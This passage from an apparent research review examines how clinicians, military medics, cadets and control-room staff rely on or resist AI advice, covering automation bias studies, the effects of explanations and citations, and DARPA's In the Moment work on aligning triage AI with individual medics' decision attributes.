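| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the grades wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Each drop in accuracy combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones, so it overstates how far wrong advice lowered accuracy below the unaided level. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, treats the study as evidence that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, not as an estimate of how much harm such advice does in routine screening.

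Very experienced readers resisted the AI's errors better in a smaller study. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers look for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, in 20 scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as normal without the AI and only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. With about three readers in each group, one unusually cautious expert could account for much of the difference from the mammogram study.

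An AI can also mislead by failing to flag something, which produces the errors of omission that Mosier and Skitka described. Sánchez reports an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Explanations of positive findings could not have helped the readers detect these cancers, because the AI had not flagged them.

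Physicians may defer to human experts in the same way they defer to AI. In another experiment Sánchez describes, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

### Ten clinicians and the age of a fetus

Nicolson and colleagues measured the effect of a model's predictions separately from that of its explanations. Nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images of the head, first without help, then with the model's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and an explanation. They judged 65 images at each stage, with at least a day between stages. The model was a prototype network, so its explanations showed the parts of training images that the new image most resembled.

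The participants' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's predictions and to 14.3 with the explanations. The second improvement was not statistically significant. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so the group would have done better by copying it. The researchers were surprised that the participants did not defer to the model more, since none of them had trained for this exact task. Sonographers normally date a pregnancy by measuring the fetus.

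Participants differed widely, which the averages do not show. With explanations, six participants became more accurate, by up to 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by up to 4.6 days. One participant's estimates fell within the model's range 49% of the time before the explanations and 98% afterwards, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. The second participant, whose error rose by 4.4 days, wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought".

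Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit from explanations. Participants who rated the explanations helpful had generally improved, with a correlation of −0.74 between agreement that they helped and the change in error. Because participants gave these ratings afterwards, a hospital could not use them to choose in advance who should see explanations, but it could let staff turn explanations off after trying them.

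The explanations did not raise trust either. Average agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, a change that could easily be due to chance. Willingness to use such algorithms in clinical practice fell from 4.3 before the study to 3.5 after it. Participants' confidence in their own estimates rose slightly, possibly because they were doing the task for the third time.

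With only ten participants, the study could have missed a moderate average benefit. The fixed order of the stages makes it hard to separate the effect of the explanations from that of practice. Some of the variation between participants would have appeared without explanations, but changes in agreement as large as 49 percentage points are unlikely to be due to chance.

### Rejecting good advice and accepting bad advice

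Clinicians sometimes favour their own judgement over an AI's advice. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to classify 24 sets of skin images as benign or malignant, before and after seeing an AI's advice without explanations. Accuracy rose by only one percentage point. The dermatologists switched to the AI's answer in 139 of the 1,384 cases where they were initially wrong and the advice was right, a relative AI reliance of 10%. They kept a correct first answer in 487 of the 569 cases where the advice was wrong, a relative self-reliance of 86%.

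Following the AI in all 1,953 of those disagreements would have given 1,384 right answers, or 71%. The dermatologists got 626 right, or 32%. They could not have known how often the AI was right when it disagreed with them. They had also already committed to an answer, a step that reduced over-reliance in some of the experiments with lay people. More experienced dermatologists relied on the AI less, so its errors affected them less, but they also benefited less from its help.

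By contrast, clinicians in a pilot study were more likely to accept wrong AI advice than to reject right advice. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) showed 59 registered nurses and nine physicians 21 fictional patients each, all with an AI recommendation. Ten recommendations were right and 11 were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 right ones (16%). They judged about two-thirds of the recommendations correctly, whereas rejecting every recommendation would have been correct 52% of the time.

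Participants rated their trust in wrong recommendations 0.77 points lower on a seven-point scale than their trust in right ones, yet they still accepted half of the wrong ones. A hospital that tracked only trust scores might conclude that its staff could tell good advice from bad. Accepting advice was also a poor strategy in this experiment, because participants learned after each case whether the recommendation had been right and lost points for accepting a wrong one.

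The 50% figure warrants caution. Participants came from a paid online panel that gave the researchers no proof of participants' qualifications. Nurses do not usually make diagnoses. In one of the two sets of cases, participants had only 45 seconds for each patient. The researchers also counted 50 missing answers as rejections, so the true acceptance rate may have been slightly higher.

### Physicians and language models

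A language model can give its reasons in ordinary medical prose, which a physician can check against the patient's notes, but access to one does not guarantee better diagnoses. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through difficult cases with or without GPT-4, a model that newer ones have long replaced. The median reasoning score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that in a second trial, of 92 physicians deciding how to manage patients, GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 percentage points and added about two minutes per case.

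The format of the model's answer may matter. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. All diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan.

| Output shown | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone |
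|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Five possible diagnoses with short reasons | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step reasoning to one diagnosis | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

Step-by-step reasoning also beat the bare diagnosis by 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2), one of the most favourable results for explanations among clinicians. Spitzer and colleagues attribute this to physicians using the reasoning to detect errors, but their data only partly support that explanation. Radiologists who saw the list of five followed a wrong first suggestion 63% to 80% of the time, compared with 30% for those who saw step-by-step reasoning. However, those who saw only a bare diagnosis followed wrong advice 25% to 31% of the time, so adding the reasoning gave no clear advantage in rejecting wrong advice.

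Radiologists also followed a correct diagnosis at least as often when the reasoning behind it was wrong (94%) as when it was right (91%). If they had been checking the reasoning closely, they should have hesitated more when it was wrong. Part of the gain may reflect better advice, since GPT-4 got one more diagnosis out of 20 right when asked to reason step by step. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for whether the advice was correct. Spitzer and colleagues found no significant effect when they compared only cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, although this also removed the cases in which the format had most influence.

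Citations appear to make physicians more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it is right. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), help from a language model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. These physicians were much more willing to change their minds than Küper's dermatologists, especially if a citation supported the model's answer.

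| Clinicians and advice | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists, advice without explanations | 10% | 86% |
| Physicians, all language-model answers | 64% | 65% |
| Physicians, answers without a supporting citation | 34% | 92% |
| Physicians, answers with a supporting citation | 77% | 35% |

Self-reliance fell from 92% to 35% when answers included citations, which suggests that physicians often took a citation as a substitute for checking. Fok and Weld would expect a citation to help if it made the answer easy to verify. If physicians had looked up the sources, they would have found the errors, and self-reliance should have stayed high. However, the researchers did not assign citations at random, so the questions with citations may have differed in other ways.

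*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in the use and critical evaluation of AI. Each diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For one group, the recommendations in three cases contained serious planted errors, while the other group's contained none. The group given the errors scored 14.0 percentage points lower on reasoning (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), and 76% of its first-choice diagnoses were correct, compared with 91% in the other group.

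About 70% of participants in each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Since only half of the second group's cases contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably greater than the average loss across all the group's cases. Training evidently did not fully protect the physicians from these errors, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether training helped.

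*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up trial, gave 72 trained physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. To reduce automation bias, half of the physicians were also shown ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a green, amber or red light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (1.4 to 13.9).

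The traffic light indicated which of ChatGPT's answers to doubt, which is what an analyst with a high discrimination loss in the Guo framework needs to know. It did not explain how ChatGPT had reached those answers. The trial tested the light and the benchmark figure together, so their separate effects are unknown. The researchers had also inserted the errors deliberately, which may have made them easy for other models to catch. Language models trained on similar text may make the same natural mistakes, in which case the light could be green when the advice is wrong.

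In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians diagnosed rare blood diseases alone, then with a language model's answer, and then with its chain of thought as well. When the model's answer was biased, their diagnoses often stayed the same or got worse after they saw it, and seeing the chain of thought did not correct them. The confidence intervals were extremely wide, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

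### Where explanations and advice helped

Explanations designed around the way a specialty reasons have had some success. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) found that such explanations increased dermatologists' trust and confidence. In a later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rates for diseased and healthy cases) of 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations.

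That gain of 2.8 points is statistically significant and larger than the average gain of about one point in experiments with lay people. As with the sonographers, the effect varied from person to person. Explanations helped 34 dermatologists, made 20 perform worse and made no difference to 22.

People working outside their specialty may have more to gain. Nicolson and colleagues cite an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which explanations helped clinicians who were not experts in reading X-rays but did not significantly improve the experts' results. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* reports a similar pattern for advice from language models. The system raised the share of correct stroke treatment decisions from 60% to 85% among non-specialists and from 67% to 83% among junior specialists. Expert specialists had little room to improve,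 and their gain was not significant.

The mammogram and aneurysm studies found that less experienced people are also easier to mislead. Xu and colleagues compared explanation formats for skin diagnoses. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports that lay participants became more prone to automation bias when a language model wrote the explanations, while experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better. Inexperience leaves more room for an explanation to help, but it also makes errors in the explanation harder to notice.

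Some clinicians catch a language model's errors. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial in which general cardiologists found clinically significant invented details in 6.5% of the responses from AMIE, a medical language model. They identified most such errors, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall with AMIE than without it. Many of the invented details were mild and easy to check against the patient's record, such as a scan finding absent from the report.

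### What the imaging studies add up to

Most published studies of clinicians report that explanations help. Ud Din and colleagues counted the results of the 51 medical imaging studies in their 2026 review, including a study in the count for an outcome only if it measured that outcome explicitly.

| Outcome | Studies | Better | Mixed | No effect | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the output | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
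| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Perceived clinical usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Protection against wrong predictions | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The table's results are most favourable for clinicians' opinions and least favourable for whether explanations stopped clinicians from accepting errors. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations did this. In one, clinicians accepted 86% of the predictions that the researchers knew to be wrong. The two successes both came from designs intended to provoke doubt, one of which presented arguments for competing diagnoses.

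The count of 23 studies in which decisions improved also overstates the benefit of explanations, because some of these studies compared explained AI with no AI. For example, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans with an accuracy of 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with predictions and saliency maps. The review counts this as a positive result, but the maps added only 0.8 percentage points, which was not significant.

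The review rated eight studies at low risk of bias and about 60% at high risk. About two-thirds of the studies (33 of 51) involved ten clinicians or fewer, and the reviewers automatically gave a high-risk rating to any with fewer than ten. At least three of the eight low-risk studies tracked clinicians' diagnoses, and none of the three found a clear benefit from explanations. One was the neurosurgery study. In another, 28 clinicians assessed breast cancer cases with increasingly detailed explanations, and the extra detail made the output harder to understand and reduced diagnostic accuracy. In the third, emergency physicians did not change their diagnoses when they saw live predictions with heat maps.

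*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed a wider range of medical work and found similarly mixed results. Explanations or displays of uncertainty were prominent in 53 studies, of which 38 reported that these features made AI easier to interpret or diagnoses more accurate. In 22, some formats added mental effort or led to over-reliance. Some studies appear in both counts because one format can help while another in the same study does harm.

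### What clinicians want and what they do

In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic as they tried a model that estimates which of four treatments a patient needs. The psychologists valued seeing how uncertain the model was, the evidence for and against each prediction, and scores that resembled their usual questionnaires. Besides explanations, they wanted continuing data on how well the model performed. They would rely on it for low-risk work, such as screening before an interview, provided that it flagged any risk of suicide.

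The experiments support much of this list. A case-by-case indication of reliability helped the physicians in the traffic-light trial, and presenting both sides of a diagnosis was one of the few designs that protected people from errors. Performance data would provide the extrinsic trust that Jacovi and colleagues describe. One of Nicolson's participants preferred such data to explanations, writing that proof of accuracy was all the explanation they needed.

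Clinicians' accounts of their own behaviour are less reliable than experiments. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of trainee general practitioners in Germany, one trainee said of an AI's answer, "I would never simply adopt it or rely on it". Most said that the decision remained theirs, and some thought that younger or less experienced colleagues were more at risk. Only three described a case in which an AI's output had been in danger of strongly influencing them. In the experiments, however, wrong advice affected trained physicians and very experienced radiologists.

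Clinicians' self-reports about explanations are also only sometimes reliable. Among the sonographers in Nicolson and colleagues' study, finding the explanations helpful was associated with better estimates. But in a study of prescribing decisions by Nagendran and colleagues, which Nicolson and colleagues cite, clinicians' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how much the explanations influenced them. In the imaging review, ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they had understood an AI's output.

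These discrepancies matter because most evidence on clinicians' trust is self-reported. In the review by Strong and colleagues, 41 of the 57 studies that measured trust used self-reports. An earlier review, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust*, found higher trust with explanations in four of seven imaging studies. One of those studies asked 295 physicians in Taiwan whether explanations would make them trust an algorithm more. It therefore measured their expectations and did not test whether they would reject the algorithm's mistakes.

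### From vignettes to practice

Researchers use written cases (vignettes) and simulated AI because they can control exactly when the advice is wrong. No ethics committee would let them plant errors in the care of real patients. These experiments can show whether wrong advice causes wrong decisions and whether a particular explanation prevents them, but not how often such errors would occur on a ward, because the researchers choose the error rate. The advice was wrong in 30% of the main test cases in the mammogram study, half in the planted-error trials and just over half in the nurses' study.

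In Jabbour's results without heat maps, the ordinary model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 points and the biased one lowered it by 11.3. If these figures held in practice, the gains and losses would cancel out when about 20% of cases received biased predictions (2.9 / 14.2). Below that rate, clinicians would be more accurate on average with the AI, but still less accurate for the patients affected by the bias.

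Results from real screening show that susceptibility to errors need not outweigh the benefits. In a Swedish trial of nearly 106,000 women, readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and their screen-reading workload fell by 44%. Sánchez notes that flagged areas on a mammogram are easy to check because the reader can look at them directly. Checking a language model's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making a diagnosis. He also warns that researchers usually design trials to detect benefits and seldom make them large enough to detect harms.

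Vignettes also leave out much of a clinician's work. Someone has already gathered the relevant facts, and the clinician cannot examine the patient or ask a colleague. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of language models used fixed written cases, whereas a doctor in a consultation forms ideas while still asking questions. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* found no experiment that gave sonographers deliberately wrong suggestions during live ultrasound scanning, where the operator moves the probe and chooses the images.

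Clinicians treating real patients may also ignore advice that they would accept in an on-screen experiment. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a randomised trial in which a language model issued red alerts for anything in a patient's record that it classified as wrong or harmful. Experts who reviewed 1,000 of these alerts considered 92% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the clinicians' decisions were justified in only 28% of cases, although, unlike the clinicians, they had not seen the patients.

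## Experiments with military personnel and infrastructure operators

Researchers have tested AI advice on soldiers much less often than on clinicians, and least often on control-room staff. DARPA, the US defence research agency, has funded much of the military work. Its Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, paid teams to build models that users could understand and trust appropriately. In a 2021 retrospective, David Gunning, who had managed the programme, and colleagues concluded that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. They also found that explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, that the effort of interpreting them could cancel the benefit, and that they were most useful when the AI was wrong.

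### Trust without an agreed right answer

DARPA's next programme on trust, In the Moment (ITM), deals with decisions that have no agreed right answer. For example, a medic with several casualties and few supplies has to choose whom to treat first, and two experienced medics may choose differently without either making a mistake. Developers therefore cannot calculate an AI's error rate on such decisions.

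DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) explains that the In the Moment (ITM) programme took its approach from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about the exact edge of an organ, so researchers accept a boundary drawn by software if it falls within the range of boundaries drawn by experts. ITM researchers similarly measure how trusted people make decisions, build an AI that decides the same way, and ask whether other professionals would hand decisions over to it.

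*DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm. Lee and See instead treat trust as an attitude, with delegation as only one of its possible results. Turek also proposes establishing appropriate trust with an alignment score, which measures how closely the AI's way of deciding matches a person's.

### How researchers calculate alignment

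The programme describes each medic by a few decision attributes. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, used four:

- Merit focus is how far a medic takes account of patients' moral responsibility for what happened.
- Affiliation focus is how far a medic favours patients with closer ties to the medic's own unit.
- Personal safety is how far a medic puts their own safety first when in danger.
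- Search or stay is how far a medic prefers looking for more casualties to treating the current ones.

*Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes one contractor's method for inferring a medic's decision attributes from choices in short scenarios. In a typical scenario, the medic sees two casualties and picks one of five courses of action, each of which reflects a stronger or weaker preference for saving the most lives. The medic's scores vary from case to case, so the researchers keep the whole spread instead of an average. They replace each score with a small, smooth curve and add these curves together into one.

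They then compare the medic's curve, P, with the AI's curve, Q, using a measure called the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

divergence = ½ × Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ × Σ q log₂(q/m)

Here p and q are the shares of choices at each score, and m is the average of p and q. The divergence is 0 if the two patterns are identical and 1 if they do not overlap, so a smaller value means closer alignment. Suppose there are only two kinds of choice, and the medic favours saving the most lives in 80% of cases. The divergence is about 0.03 for an AI that does so in 60% of cases and about 0.28 for one that does so in 20%.

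This comparison doesn't account for which choice the medic made in which case. If the medic and the AI each favoured saving the most lives in half of the scenarios, but in opposite halves, their patterns would match perfectly although they never agreed. Another weakness is the small number of questions. Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 scenario questions, but they used about 12 per attribute in one study and six per scenario in the next. They later estimated each person's attributes by comparing that person's answers with those of a larger reference group. McVay and colleagues define their score more generally, as the relationship between a participant's decisions in the assessment and the AI's decisions.

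### How an AI is set to match a medic

Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, set a language model's priorities with a written instruction that defined an attribute, such as fairness, and described how someone with a high or low level of it would decide. They ran the model five times with the "high" version and five times with the "low" version, counting each choice as a vote. When the target was high fairness, they scored each option by subtracting its "low" votes from its "high" votes, so an option with four "high" votes and one "low" vote scored 3.

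They tested this on 62 triage scenarios in which cognitive scientists had labelled the options. Llama 2 13B, a 2023 model, chose an option that matched the target 83% of the time for high targets and 86% for low ones, compared with about 50% without instructions. The method barely helped Falcon 7B, another model from that period.

A later method separates scoring from choosing. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, have a language model write a reason and then score every option on every attribute from 0 to 1. A simple formula then selects the option whose scores s are closest to the target profile t:

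distance = √Σ(sᵢ − tᵢ)²

Suppose a medic's profile is 0.2 for merit focus and 0.8 for affiliation focus. An option that scores 0.3 and 0.7 is 0.14 from the profile, and one that scores 0.9 and 0.8 is 0.70 from it, so the software chooses the first. A user can see exactly how the scores led to the choice, although an opaque model produces the scores. Developers can also switch to another medic's profile without scoring the options again.

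### What military medics preferred

McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division, including 52 combat medics, and report results for 64. Participants first completed the attribute assessment, then saw decisions by three AIs and rated their trust in each. One AI was set to a profile close to the participant's own, one was set to a distant profile, and the third was a baseline with no target profile.

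Participants trusted an AI more if its decisions resembled their own, but the relationship was weak. The correlation was 0.22 when the AI matched one attribute and 0.23 when it matched several, so similarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust.

Alignment had a clearer effect on delegation. Each one-unit rise in alignment multiplied the odds of preferring to delegate by 2.75, which would raise a 50% chance to 73%. McVay and colleagues do not say how large a unit is, so the practical size of this effect is hard to judge. When participants had to choose between the aligned AI and the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time.

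The correlation can be weak even if most participants choose the same AI. For example, one medic might rate the aligned AI 4.5 out of 5 and the baseline 4.0, while a more sceptical medic rates them 2.5 and 2.0. Most of the variation in ratings comes from the difference between the medics, yet both choose the aligned AI. Participants also chose between two AI systems, so the result does not show how many would have preferred to decide for themselves or ask a colleague.

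Two documents from Kitware, the contractor that built some of the AI systems, describe the programme's second-phase target differently. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes it as raising the preference for aligned over baseline systems from 60% to 85%. *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes it as raising the share of human decisions delegated to AI from 60% to 85%. The forced-choice result fits the first description but is not evidence about whether the programme has met the second target.

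Earlier ITM studies found less consistent effects. In a trial with 32 military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and paramedics, Cohn and colleagues found no significant link between alignment and trust. For the next study, they added injury-severity scores to the scenarios to make the trade-offs clearer. This time, alignment on saving the most lives predicted trust, but alignment on survivors' quality of life did not. Both predicted trust only after the researchers recalculated the results with a new scoring method. Because they developed the method in response to the initial results, it needs confirmation on new participants.

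The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) also tried the programme's methods at Colchester and Brize Norton in October 2025. Medics completed scenarios on a computer and in virtual reality, then reviewed decisions by another "medic" and learned only afterwards that it was an AI. Dstl's account, *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026, gives no results.

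### Is the preference warranted?

Medics may be willing to delegate to an AI that does not warrant their trust. Jacovi and colleagues propose that trust is warranted only if it would change when someone made the system better or worse. McVay and colleagues varied how closely the AI's priorities matched the medic's, but not its medical competence. Their results therefore cannot show whether medics would stop delegating to an AI that shared their priorities but failed to recognise internal bleeding.

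People may also prefer an AI that shares their mistakes. Suppose a medic and an AI each make a serious error in 10% of cases. If the errors are independent, both are wrong in only 1% of cases, so a medic who reviews the AI's decisions has a chance of catching most of its errors. If the AI copies the medic so closely that both err in the same cases, that figure rises to 10%, and the medic catches none of the AI's errors.

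Law also constrains some of the attributes. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which the wounded are treated. A medic who treats a lightly injured comrade before a badly injured prisoner breaks that rule, yet an AI that copied the medic's choice would receive a high alignment score.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a rational person deciding whether to delegate to an AI would consider the accuracy of its beliefs and the actions it can take, as well as its values. An AI whose priorities differ slightly from that person's may still be the better delegate if it judges injuries more accurately than a medic or can act when the medic cannot. Letting an AI handle whatever problem arises would require nearly perfect agreement on values and complete trust in its beliefs.

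The programme's defence is that error rates cannot settle disagreements about values. Turek, who managed ITM, argued at its launch that fixed risk values would not work in combat, where circumstances and commanders' intentions change. On this view, a medic choosing an AI to act for them has the same reason to care about its priorities as when choosing a human deputy.

Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some people may trust an AI to act for them when the stakes are high only if it reasons as they do and truthfully reports that reasoning. In their survey of 150 people recruited online in the US, a majority preferred such an AI in five of 16 areas, including military targeting and the allocation of medical resources. But participants were told to assume that all the AI systems were equally accurate. Someone would have to establish that equal accuracy before relying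 on an alignment score.

The defence is therefore convincing for the part of a decision that depends on values, if separate tests show that the AI is medically competent and if the chosen priorities are lawful. Someone must also decide whose priorities the AI should follow. Dstl suggests that practitioners guided by an experienced medic's principles could triage and treat larger groups of people more quickly. But practitioners with different priorities would probably be less willing to delegate to an AI that followed those principles, even if the medic's judgement was better than theirs.

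Explanations may not correct this tendency. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, showed 263 civilians without medical training simulated triage decisions by an AI. Some saw explanations automatically, some had to press a button to see them, and some received none. The odds of higher trust were 1.87 times as high when the AI's decision matched the participant's own. Removing explanations appeared to lower trust, but the difference was not statistically significant. Explanations had the most effect when the participant already agreed with the AI, so Smith and colleagues suggest that explanations reinforce trust rather than create it. If so, they would do little to help people notice a mistake they share with the AI.

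### From triage to cyber defence

ITM's second phase, which began in April 2025, extends the work to cyber security. Defenders have to balance confidentiality (keeping information secret), integrity (keeping it accurate) and availability (keeping systems running). For example, disconnecting an infected server at a power company may stop data theft but also cut off a service the control room needs.

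Kitware's newer software predicts which attributes matter in a given situation before comparing the options. The company is testing it in simulated networks with AI agents that defend systems autonomously. Its accounts contain no results from experiments with security staff, so they cannot yet be assumed to share the medics' preferences. Cyber defence offers more chances to check competence than battlefield triage, because a simulation can record whether an attack succeeded and how long a service was down.

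DARPA's ambitions have grown since 2022. Its current programme description, *In the Moment*, refers to aligning "super intelligence" with individual people, but the published experiments used ordinary language models to choose from short lists of options.

### Identifying aircraft

Some military tasks have right answers, so researchers can count how often people accept wrong advice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the US, China and Russia, to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Participants learned three identifying features, such as the shape of the tail, and practised five times with feedback. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their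 answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right and whether its source was described as extensively tested or still in testing.

People with a little knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change their answers after AI advice. With other characteristics held constant, their predicted chance of switching was 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as aversion to AI among novices, over-reliance among people with a little knowledge, and more appropriate reliance among the best informed.

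The switch rate alone cannot establish this, because it counts both switches to right answers and switches to wrong ones. Participants averaged 53% correct in practice, barely better than guessing between two options. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow a source described as well tested, but that description raised the switch rate by less than two percentage points.

Military trainees were harder to mislead than other young people who had attended university. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The figures for wrong advice cover the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide, and are adjusted for age, sex, practice results and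 attitudes to AI.

| Measure | General public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Average trust in AI, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Wrong AI recommendations followed | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The cadets and the public reported almost the same trust in AI, but the cadets changed to a wrong answer less than half as often. If people's first answers were about as accurate as their practice answers, the difference is even larger, because wrong advice would have overturned roughly a third of the public's correct answers (18.2 / 52) and a tenth of the cadets' (8.3 / 77). The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for supposedly extensively tested sources as for untested ones, while the public hardly distinguished between them.

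Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' results, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The training was not randomly assigned. The cadets took part in 2025, while the public took part in 2022, before ChatGPT had made AI advice familiar to many people. All the cadets attended one selective American academy, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey.

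The study's finding about rejecting good advice is less reliable. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of all trials with AI advice. Since only about half of those trials contained correct advice, this would mean that people rejected roughly nine out of ten correct recommendations, which is implausible for cadets who usually identified the aircraft correctly by themselves. The researchers counted advice as followed only when someone switched to it, so the 45% appears to include people who already had the right answer and kept it. The figure therefore cannot show whether the cadets' resistance to wrong advice made them reject good advice too.

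### Officers' attitudes and explanations of plans

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, using a conjoint experiment, in which people judge hypothetical systems whose features vary at random. The officers' trust in AI for strategic decisions depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations. The experiment measured their stated preferences but did not test whether they would notice when a system gave bad advice.

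The University of Melbourne's *Explaining AI decisions* describes experiments, funded by Australia's defence department, in which people allocated resources with help from an AI planning agent. The researchers based explanations of the agent's plans on theories of how people understand complex situations, with the aim of informing military commanders. Participants performed better and trusted the agent more with these explanations than without any.

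Explanations may work better for planning than for image recognition, because a person can compare a plan's steps with its goal. But the university's summary omits the size of the improvement, the number of participants, whether any of them served in the armed forces, and how people responded to bad plans. The result led to a three-year project on complex maritime situations, in which intelligence analysts need to judge both a decision and the information behind it.

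### Control rooms

There is much less experimental evidence on infrastructure operators, and it gives little basis for estimating how often grid, nuclear or security staff would accept wrong advice from a current AI model.

An earlier study of air traffic controllers had results similar to those from the military medics. In 2014 Brian Hilburn, Carl Westin and Clark Borst reported a simulation in which 16 professional controllers first resolved conflicts between aircraft by themselves. Later the controllers received advice presented as automated, which was either their own earlier solution in disguise or a colleague's different solution. They accepted their own solutions more often and responded to them faster. With so few controllers and no real AI, the study cannot be used to predict how people will respond to a modern system, but it supports the idea that professionals prefer advice that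 matches their own way of working. As with the medics, that preference does not show that the advice was better.

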